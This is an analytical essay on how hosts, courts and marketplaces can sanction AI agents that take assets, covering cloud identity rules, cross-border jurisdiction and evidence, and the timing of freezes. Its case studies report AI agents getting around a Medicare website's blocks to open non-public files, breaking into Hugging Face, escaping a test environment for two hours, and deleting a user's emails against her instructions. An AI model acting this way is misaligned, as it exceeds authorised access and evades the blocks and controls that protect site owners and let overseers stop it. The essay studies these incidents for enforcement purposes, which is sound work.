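A large service can be slow to return after a suspension. When Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, Parler was offline for about five weeks. It had millions of users and a lot of data, and other companies were reluctant to host it. An agent, by contrast, may consist of a program, some notes and a few passwords, which its principal can copy in minutes.

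*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among others or move to another country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that providers would have to share information. In the audits it describes, each provider calculates a customer's total computing by multiplying the chips' peak speed by their number, their rate of use and the seconds they ran. Adding up the totals from all providers could expose a company secretly training a large model on several clouds, but an agent that steals credits would use too little computing to stand out. To catch it, hosts would need a shared list of expelled customers, like the one card networks keep for merchants.

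Moving to another provider is harder for an established firm. If A runs its website, payroll and customer records on the same cloud account as the agent, a suspension may stop all of them. The threat of suspension therefore works best against firms that courts can also reach, because they have assets and an address.

### Rules on identifying cloud customers

Identity checks could make it harder for a principal expelled by a host to start again, because it could not return under the same name. In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers. BIS, the department's export-control agency, said that foreign resellers would have to do so too. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from using American machines. American customers would not have had to prove their identity, so the rule would have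 done little about an agent whose principal was a US firm.

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* had no coherent scope and gave too little guidance on what an adequate check would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred programmes in which providers deter abuse by following good security practice, without having to identify customers. A public archive still listed the rule as not final in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn it since.

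American regulators have instead used export controls on chips to reach cloud customers. Since January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) has required Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to screen remote users with "rigorous" procedures. A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing, with a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200 chips. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers, and if the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier can be treated as knowing that it does.

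A data centre may also have to identify its customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). That would help with agents that reach a model through another company's app, but the rule covers only very large users and is about their nationality. An agent can steal using a single machine, so its user may be too small for the rule to cover, and a data centre can comply fully without knowing whether a customer's agent steals.

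The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed that bill 369 to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*).

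In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires consumer marketplaces to verify their traders, but it doesn't require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers. China goes furthest, with a Cybersecurity Law that requires real-name registration for network access and many online services. Cloud companies ask for this registration before they rent out servers on the mainland. Network operators must keep logs for at least six months. Rules from 2023 also require companies that offer generative AI to the public to restrict or cut off users they find breaking the law, report them, and keep the records.

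Some companies check identity even when no law requires it. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations before their software could use some of its most advanced models. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A principal who wanted to keep returning after suspensions would then need other people's documents.

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts checks like these for early access to the most advanced systems but opposes broader duties because it predicts they would discourage speech and innovation and put private data at risk. It recommends first trying heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security. Better security would help B regardless of who the taker was, but heavier penalties wouldn't help if nobody could identify the taker.

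### Three levels of control

A host's power depends largely on where the agent's model runs. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and let customers send requests through an interface. Others publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run the model. The operator of an open-weight model can rent machines or buy them.

| Where the model runs | What the host can do | What remains if the host does nothing |
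|---|---|---|
| On its developer's servers, behind an interface | Read requests, refuse some of them, or end the customer's access | Suspension by the marketplace, frozen payments, a claim against the principal |
| Open weights on rented machines | Shut down the machines, and preserve the disks for a court | The same, though the model's developer can no longer intervene |
| Open weights on the operator's own hardware | There is no host, although an internet provider can disconnect the operator | The same, and a court or the police can seize the hardware if they can find it |

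The milder sanctions become unavailable further down the table. A model's developer can refuse a single suspicious request and let A's other work continue. The owner of a rented machine can usually only leave it on or shut it down. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, and the operator can train the model further so that it stops refusing.

But operators give something up at each step. They lose access to the best hosted models, though they hardly need one to write a false invoice. A cloud customer can leave no trace but an email address, while someone who owns the machines has physical property in a particular place, which a creditor can seize. The owner can also run only as many copies of the agent as those machines can hold.

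An operator can also mix the levels. OpenClaw, a popular agent program that Desai and Riedl describe, runs on the user's own computer but can send its requests to Claude or another model. If Anthropic cut off the user, the program and its files would remain on the computer, and the user could connect the program to an open-weight model.

The marketplace has the same power over its own accounts at all three levels, because A's agent has to use an account there to take B's credits, wherever its model runs. The marketplace also sees the invoice and B's complaint together, which a cloud company does not. It is therefore usually a better enforcer than the cloud company, except when the taking happens outside any marketplace.

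### Are software limits stronger than law?

Desai and Riedl claim that ordinary software engineering constrains AI agents in ways "arguably stronger" than the law constrains human agents. The claim builds on their point that an agent can do only what other companies' servers accept.

In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a historian asks an AI agent to buy any work on an obscure theory and sets no price limit. Two sellers' pricing programs have pushed a rare book to $24 million, as happened on Amazon in 2011. The agent tries to buy it, the card company's software declines the purchase because the price exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports the failure. A human agent with apparent authority could have signed a contract for the book and left a court to decide who had to pay. Desai and Riedl add that if a company's agents cause too many returns and disputed payments, other businesses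 can refuse to deal with them.

The claim is convincing for mistakes that a numerical limit can prevent, such as overspending. It is weaker for theft and fraud that look like ordinary requests. A $500 invoice can be within the spending limit even if nobody did the work, and a server will open an account for a thief who has the right password. The argument also assumes that the server's owner loses by carrying out the request, but a dealer in stolen customer lists has no reason to refuse one from an agent.

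Not all agents work through narrow interfaces, either. OpenClaw can run any command its user could type into the terminal, including commands that delete files or run new programs. Desai and Riedl mention a security researcher at Meta whose emails OpenClaw deleted against her instructions. They also note that malicious users initiated all the malicious behaviour in published case studies of OpenClaw. That is reassuring about the software, but it doesn't help B, because A may be a malicious user.

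When B's own server refuses a request, B is relying on a better fortification, as in Grossman and Kim's model, rather than on third-party enforcement. The arrangement ends anarchy only when a marketplace or card company applies the limit on behalf of both sides.

### Mistakes, rivals and immunity

A host that suspends accounts readily will often suspend honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of its million accounts belong to thieves, and its software flags 90 per cent of the thieves and 0.5 per cent of the honest customers. It would flag 900 thieves and 4,995 honest customers, so about 85 per cent of the suspensions would be mistakes unless someone reviewed the flags first.

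Getting a mistake corrected can be difficult. In 2021 Google closed a father's account after its software flagged photographs he had taken of his young son for a doctor. The San Francisco police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Parler sued Amazon, arguing that it had been owed 30 days' notice. The judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because the contract appeared to allow immediate suspension. EU law requires a host to give reasons when it suspends a customer over illegal material or a breach of its terms. It also gives users of online platforms a right to complain and have the decision reviewed, but not every customer of a cloud company has that right.

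The host may also compete with the customer. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Nobody had accused Windsurf of theft, and a supplier is generally free to choose its customers. But if the same company can also suspend agents for theft, a rival can't easily tell whether an accusation is honest or meant to hurt a competitor. Marketplaces that run their own agents have the same conflict of interest.

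The law often protects a host that does nothing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering their ordinary services to everyone and failing to remove the terrorists' supporters. Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from many claims over what their users post, although how far it covers an agent's conduct is uncertain. In the EU, a host can lose its protection if it knows of illegal activity and does not act promptly, so a well-documented complaint from B has more force there.

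Making hosts liable once they receive a complaint gives them a reason to act, but also a reason to suspend anyone a competitor accuses. A host could do less harm by blocking only the agent's access to the disputed account, or by suspending the agent for a few days pending a review, much like a short freeze of stablecoins. These limits also help keep justified suspensions effective, because a firm that fears a mistaken suspension will keep a second host ready and can switch to it after any suspension.

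## Enforcement across borders

A court order loses most of its force outside the country that issued it. In the original models of anarchy, states have no authority above them. Firms A and B are each subject to courts, but if they are in different countries, there may be no single court with power over the taker, the evidence and the money.

### Four questions about jurisdiction

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for four questions: which court may hear a case, which country's law applies, who can compel evidence, and who can seize assets. Suppose firm A, in India, runs its agent on rented machines in the United States. The agent takes $50,000 in tokens from firm B in Germany and sends them to A's account at an exchange in Singapore.

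| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Which court may hear the case? | A German court, because B lost the tokens there, or an Indian court, because A is there |
| Which law applies? | In a German court, probably German law |
| Who can compel evidence? | A US court for the host's records, and a Singapore court for the exchange's |
| Who can seize assets? | A Singapore court for the tokens, and an Indian court for A's other property |

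The second answer follows from an EU rule that the law of the country where the damage occurs governs most wrongs outside contract. If A and B trade under a marketplace's terms, those terms may name a different court and law. AAA-ICDR warns that it may be unclear which jurisdiction governs a deal between agents.

B could win in Germany and still collect nothing. Singapore's courts generally enforce a foreign judgment of this kind only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or accepted its court's authority, and A did neither. In India, B would have to file a new lawsuit based on the German judgment.

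B would do better to begin in Singapore, where the tokens are. In *CLM v CLN* (2022), Singapore's High Court froze cryptocurrency that unknown thieves had taken from an American. Starting there also saves money. If B has to pay $15,000 for proceedings in each of three countries and has a 70 per cent chance of full recovery, the smallest claim worth bringing is about $64,000. If proceedings in Singapore are enough, that minimum falls to about $21,000.

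### How evidence crosses borders

Police who need records from abroad traditionally use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence. To get the American host's logs, German authorities would send a request to the US Justice Department. Its lawyers would check the request against American legal standards and ask a US judge for an order. The host would give the logs to American officials, who would pass them to Germany.

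A White House review group reported in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States for evidence took about ten months on average. In 2014 the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found that six to 24 months was normal. A host that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have the relevant ones by then, so police have to ask for preservation first. Under the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, one member country can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares the full request.

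The US CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route by allowing the US government to make agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American companies. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. According to the Justice Department, British authorities sent more than 20,000 requests in the first two years. Almost all were for live interception, so the total is weak evidence of how well the agreement works for stored logs.

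The EU went further with a regulation on electronic evidence that applies from 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's office or representative in another. The provider has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, and fines can reach 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The regulation also covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU, so German authorities could use it to get records from many American hosts.

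All these routes are for criminal investigations, so B cannot use them. But B can ask a US federal court, under a statute called section 1782, to order a company there to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit. The judge can refuse, and American privacy law still protects the contents of the messages between A and its agent.

### How judgments cross borders

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its members to enforce one another's civil judgments. It took effect between the EU and Ukraine in 2023 and in Britain in July 2025. The United States has signed it but not ratified it.

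Even if A were in a member country, the convention might not help B much. For wrongs outside contract, it covers personal injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the harmful act took place in the country that gave the judgment. Tokens are not tangible, and A's agent was running in the United States. The convention also does not treat freezing orders or other temporary measures as judgments. It would be more useful if B sued A in A's home country and then pursued A's assets in another member country.

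Rulings in contract disputes are easier to enforce abroad. A separate Hague convention of 2005, whose members include the EU, Britain and Singapore, generally requires them to enforce the judgments of a court that both parties chose in advance. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. If the marketplace's terms had sent A and B to arbitration, B could seek to enforce the same award in Singapore and then in India.

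### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has money and admits what its agent did, so the case tests cross-border enforcement without the usual problems of finding who did it and collecting money from them.

According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to research Australia's public spending on medicine. When the website blocked its requests, the agent got around the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government released in November, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public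 data from another government health body. Albanese dates the breach to 18 June, though it was already early on 19 June in eastern Australia.

Information Age gives the following sequence of events:

- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at an address for security tips from the public.
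- **11 September.** Agency staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September.** The agency confirmed the weakness, rated its impact "low" and took the website offline.
- **19 September.** The prime minister's office learned of the breach.

The weakness therefore stayed open for more than twelve weeks, and OpenAI did not warn Australia until five days before it was closed. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

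Parliament then sought an explanation. A Senate inquiry wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asking them to appear, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). A separate joint committee held a hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who apologised.

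Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon also said the company now monitored models in training in real time. This monitoring had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

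### What Australia could compel

Australia learned most of what it knows because OpenAI cooperated. The table compares the powers it already had with what happened.

| What Australia needed | Existing power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the breach | Reporting duties apply to whoever runs the system, not to the intruder | OpenAI sent an email when it chose to |
| OpenAI's records | Police can ask the US government for help if they open a criminal investigation | OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence |
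| Testimony | Parliament can summon people in Australia but cannot enforce a summons abroad | Altman declined, and Kwon came |
| A penalty | Prosecutors can bring charges for unauthorised access | Police had opened no investigation by November |

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

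Australia's computer offences cover acts abroad that have results in Australia, so location was not the main obstacle to a prosecution. But the basic offence requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. A company can be guilty if it authorised or permitted the crime, even tacitly, but OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, though no court has decided that. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges.

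Australia's CLOUD Act agreement would probably not have helped. It covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the maximum for the basic offence of unauthorised access is two. The CLOUD Act also forbids agreements that let a foreign government target an American company, so police can use the agreement to get a suspect's records from OpenAI, but not if OpenAI itself is under investigation. Police would probably have had to rely on mutual legal assistance, which is slow.

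On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It plans to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, and it will consider creating an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Under such an offence, prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The government expects to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

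A duty to report is hard to enforce if the victim would not otherwise notice the breach. If authorities discover one unreported breach in ten, the penalty for silence has to be about nine times what reporting would cost the company. Lowering the cost of reporting is therefore as useful as raising the penalty. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says Parliament's joint committee recommends that regulators should not be able to use certain compulsory reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently, so a company that reports a breach could still be penalised.

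The new rules would also have to work on companies that train their models abroad. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so Australia could generally collect a penalty only from what the company owns or earns in Australia. In an October letter to Albanese, the committee proposed letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That condition would give Australia no leverage over a company that trains elsewhere. The committee's final report suggests that such companies could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, which would again depend on cooperation.

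### States that cannot help and states that will not

The US government did not protect OpenAI from Australia. Other takers live in states that are unable or unwilling to act against them, and inability calls for a different remedy than unwillingness does.

In 2000 a student in the Philippines released the ILOVEYOU virus, which infected millions of computers around the world. Philippine prosecutors had to drop the case against him because the country had no suitable law against hacking. The legislature passed one within weeks, but too late to apply to him. Treaties, training and money can help states that lack such laws.

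Russia is evidently able to act against ransomware groups. In January 2022 its security service arrested members of one such group, REvil, and said it was acting at the request of the United States. But Russia rarely does this for foreign victims, and its constitution forbids extraditing citizens. A state that does not want to help may claim that it cannot. One way to test the claim is to offer investigators and equipment and see whether the state accepts them.

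North Korea is the extreme case because the thieves work for the state. United Nations experts reported in 2024 that they were investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Identifying the attackers and proving a crime does very little to help victims, since no North Korean court will order the attackers to repay. Victims can recover only funds that pass through a third party. The table shows how much authorities or companies froze or seized after thefts that US authorities attribute to North Korea.

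| Theft | Taken | Frozen or seized | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, a blockchain network for games, March 2022 | About $620 million | About $36 million, by US and Norwegian authorities by early 2023 | 6% |
| Four thefts from exchanges and payment companies, 2023 | About $380 million | About $15 million, which the US Justice Department sought to forfeit in 2025 | 4% |
| Bybit, an exchange, February 2025 | About $1.4 billion | About 4 per cent, by the company's count that April | 4% |
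| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | About $2.85 billion within days | 45% |

The Ronin and Bybit thieves took mostly ether, while the Binance thieves took many stablecoins that issuers could freeze. The large difference in recovery is therefore probably due more to the kind of token than to the thieves' location, although issuers and exchanges may also have become quicker to react. The figures come from different stages of the investigations, so they are only roughly comparable.

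An ordinary criminal could get much of the same protection by running AI agents from a country that will not help foreign investigators. Those investigators could not tell whether an agent was following its instructions or breaking them, because they cannot question the principal or examine its records.

### Sanctions and pressure on intermediaries

A state can forbid its own people and companies to deal with a thief it cannot arrest. If the United States puts a North Korean group on its sanctions list, an American exchange that receives the group's tokens has to block them. Foreign banks often follow the list too, because they need access to dollars.

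States can also act against companies that help thieves spend stolen money. In October 2025 the US Treasury cut Cambodia's Huione Group off from the American financial system after finding that it had laundered at least $4 billion, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. Such measures can make stolen money harder to use, but they do not return it to the victims.

Sanctions are harder to apply to software that nobody controls. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum that mix different people's tokens, because North Korean thieves had used it. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the programs nobody could alter were not property that the Treasury could block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. An AI agent that kept running without any principal could raise a similar problem, though the Treasury would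 still have power over the companies that served it.

### Model laws on automated contracting

Countries can also reduce disputes by adopting the same rules. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which confirms that a contract can be valid even if no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out.

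The model law also prevents B from relying on an action by A's agent if A could not reasonably have expected the action and B knew, or should have known, that A did not expect it. An example might be an agent selling computing time for a thousandth of the normal price. If countries shared a rule like this, it would matter less which country's law applied to the deal.

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and this one deals with contracts, not theft. It would not give B the host's logs or the tokens in Singapore.

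### Reachable assets and the agent's location

A's principal place of business and its agent's location affect B's chances much less than the location of A's assets. Let K be the value of everything A owns in countries whose courts would act for B, and let q be the chance that one of them orders A to pay. If A has already spent the stolen tokens, worth L, and the law allows a large enough penalty, the expected sanction removes A's profit when

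qK ≥ L.

With L = $50,000 and an even chance of an order, A needs at least $100,000 in reachable assets. A firm with $1 million in assets, of which only $30,000 is reachable, has far too little to lose.

Moving the agent from an American host to a foreign one doesn't change K. It may lower q, because the new host's records may be harder to get, but A can still lose its property and customers, which are much more expensive to move than a program is to copy. OpenAI could train its models in almost any country, but a regulator could still stop it from serving its Australian customers. North Korean thieves have no such business to lose, so authorities can reach only the tokens in transit.

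A deposit can also put assets within a court's reach before a dispute arises. A German marketplace could require A to leave $50,000 with a German bank before A's agent may trade. If the agent then took B's tokens, a German court could order the bank to pay B from the deposit without help from India, the United States or Singapore.

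## Agents that act faster than legal process

A deposit stays in the bank while a court decides who should have it, but tokens may not stay in a wallet that long. Firm A's agent can send firm B's $50,000 in tokens through a hundred accounts before anyone at B reads an alert.

Three delays separate a taking from an effective response:

- **Detection** is the time until somebody notices that assets are missing.
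- **Attribution** is the time until somebody connects the taking with an agent and its principal.
- **The order** is the time until someone with power over the assets or the agent decides to act and the decision takes effect.

A lawsuit against A has to wait for all three, but a hold on a wallet can skip attribution.

### Late penalties and late freezes

A slow penalty can still deter a principal that expects to be found and to be able to pay. Delay weakens the threat gradually, since money owed later costs less today. At an interest rate of 8 per cent a year, a $100,000 penalty is equivalent to about $86,000 today if it is due in two years, and about $46,000 if it is due in ten.

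That assumes a principal that plans years ahead. The agent in the earlier example on reputation valued tomorrow's credits at 0.95 of today's. At that rate, a penalty two weeks away matters about half as much as one today, so a sanction that takes two years has to fall on the principal to have any effect.

A freeze loses its value much faster. Suppose stolen assets leave the reach of anyone who could freeze them with a half-life h, meaning that half of what remains within reach is gone after each period of length h. The share still recoverable after a delay T is then

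2^(−T/h).

The half-lives in this table are illustrative.

| Time until the freeze | h = one hour | h = one day | h = ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes (automatic hold) | 89% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| One hour | 50% | 97% | 99.7% |
| One day (urgent court order) | Almost nothing | 50% | 93% |
| 20 days | Nothing | Almost nothing | 25% |

With a half-life of one hour, a hold placed after ten minutes would save about $44,500 of B's $50,000, and a court order after one day would save less than a cent. To save 90 per cent, the freeze has to come within about 0.15 half-lives, which is nine minutes here. If an agent cut the half-life to one minute, the freeze would have to come within nine seconds.

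T includes the time before anyone notices the theft, so a fast order can't make up for slow detection. If B takes three hours to notice, even an instant freeze saves only an eighth of the money.

### How fast stolen assets move

The security company Blockaid studied 60 attacks on cryptocurrency projects between January and August 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies*, the thieves made their first transfer after a median of 17 minutes. In 13 of the 59 cases with timing data, they did so within a minute. By early September, victims had recovered only 0.8 per cent of the $1.18 billion stolen.

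A first transfer doesn't necessarily put stolen assets out of reach. If a thief moves stablecoins to another wallet, the issuer can still freeze them. But about $287 million of the stolen assets were still at known addresses where nobody could block them, so a faster response would not have helped.

Laundering takes much longer than the first transfer. Finance.ua's *В 2025 году из криптопроектов похитили более $4 млрд* reports on the analytics firm Global Ledger's study of 2025 crypto thefts. In the second half of the year, the fastest thieves moved funds within two seconds, and in 84.6 per cent of cases the money moved before the victim announced the theft. But laundering took 10.6 days on average, up from eight in the first half. If 99 per cent of the money is out of reach by day 10.6, the half-life of the recoverable money is about 1.6 days, and a court order that takes one day to obtain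 would save about 65 per cent. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since a thief who swaps stablecoins for ether in the first hour puts the money beyond the issuer's reach long before the laundering ends.

The Binance theft gives a more direct measurement. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports that funds began to leave at about 4:20 pm Eastern Time and that the freezes had started by 5:14 pm. Tether's claim of 30 minutes, reported by The Paypers, may count from a later starting point. Between the first withdrawals and the freezes, the thieves put $500 million in stablecoins into a wallet for swapping and turned $325 million of it into ether over nearly 20 minutes. That was roughly a tenth of the stablecoins they had stolen, which implies a half-life of five or six hours.

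The thieves apparently received only $285 million in ether for those $325 million, a loss of 12 per cent. Selling that much quickly moves the price against the seller, which slows large thefts. It would hardly slow a theft of $50,000, because an agent could swap that amount in a single transaction at close to the market price. The small thefts that courts are least likely to hear about may therefore also have the shortest half-lives.

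Courts have rarely acted this fast. The insurer in *AA v Persons Unknown* got its order about two months after paying the ransom, LCX got its freeze nearly five months after the theft, and Binance's order took 20 days. Much of that time went on tracing and preparation. The English High Court keeps a judge on duty outside office hours for emergencies, so a victim with its evidence ready can get an order within a day, though even that may be too slow. Few victims have their evidence ready on the day of the theft.

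### The Hugging Face timetable

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, shows all three delays in a case where the agents' principal, OpenAI, was identifiable, solvent and willing to publish what it found. OpenAI was testing internal models when its agents broke in. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

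| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible, and says so publicly the next day | 7 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical account | 44 |
| 9 September | A Senate subcommittee demands answers and records from OpenAI | 58 |
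| By 30 September | California has announced an investigation, and the public knows of an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 79 |
| October | The FTC and California serve subpoenas | About 80 to 110 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |

No legal process could have stopped this attack, which ended three days before the public heard of it. Attribution took a week and came from OpenAI, but a principal that wanted to stay hidden would not have disclosed its role.

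The later steps could only produce information, penalties and changes in conduct. Senator Josh Hawley's letter contained 16 detailed questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*.

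Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the incident "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim over conduct that harms a whole community. This avoids having to prove intent under US hacking law. Mondaq notes that no court has yet ruled on criminal liability for autonomous hacking, but that deliberately avoiding knowledge can count as knowledge. A company that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning of break-ins would therefore have a weak defence.

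California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a false statement reached. Unless the court does so here, the loss of profits and the court's power over future testing matter much more than the penalties.

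An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident, before any court order required it to. No court has ruled on the allegations. It is hard to tell how far the company was responding to the threat of legal action and how far to bad publicity.

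The complaint also alleges that on 20 September OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI owned the machines and needed nobody's permission to switch them off. If the agent had been draining accounts at a rate that halved the balances every hour, three quarters of the money would have gone during those two hours.

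### Trading halts and the Flash Crash

Stock exchanges had to deal with fast software long before AI agents existed, and they treated stopping the damage and finding out who caused it as separate tasks. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by several per cent within minutes. At 2:45 pm an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds in the most important share-index future. Buyers returned, and prices soon recovered most of the fall. The stock exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before the crash.

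Attributing the crash took far longer. Regulators published their explanation almost five months later. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had used software to place large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. In January 2020, nearly ten years after the crash, a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in custody and a year of home confinement. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

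The five-second pause worked without anyone having to determine who was at fault. It applied to everyone in that market, placed very little burden on each of them and relied on a signal that the exchange could observe directly. After the crash, US regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares, which now usually last five minutes.

Theft is much harder to detect than a price crash. A 10 per cent price fall in a minute is plainly abnormal, but a $50,000 transfer from B's wallet looks the same whether B's agent or a thief sent it. Exchanges also coordinate their halts under a common regulator, whereas a thief can leave one agent marketplace for another that has no halt. Even in share trading, automatic pauses can misfire. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges triggered nearly 1,300 of them in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped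 trading, so the pauses probably added to the confusion.

### Holds, waiting periods and provisional decisions

A marketplace could write authority to act into its terms before any dispute begins. The terms might let it hold a transfer for an hour if the amount is more than ten times the account's usual payment and the recipient is new. Members agree to this when they join, so the operator doesn't need a court order to hold a transfer. The law can grant similar authority. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

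A waiting period applies to every transfer of a certain kind, suspicious or not. South Korean banks, for example, make customers wait 30 minutes before they can withdraw a transfer of a million won or more from a cash machine. If every transfer must wait for a time S, a freeze saves 100 per cent when T is no longer than S, and a share of 2^(−(T − S)/h) otherwise. Suppose B needs three hours to notice a theft and get the marketplace to act, and h is one hour. With no waiting period, the freeze saves 12.5 per cent. A two-hour wait raises this to 50 per cent, and a three-hour wait raises it to 100 per cent.

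Delaying a $50,000 payment by two hours loses less than a dollar in interest. The delay matters more because an agent may need computing time immediately, and the seller won't supply it until the payment is final. A marketplace could reduce this problem by delaying only large payments to new recipients. Thieves would respond by splitting their transfers, so the limit has to apply to an account's daily total rather than to each payment.

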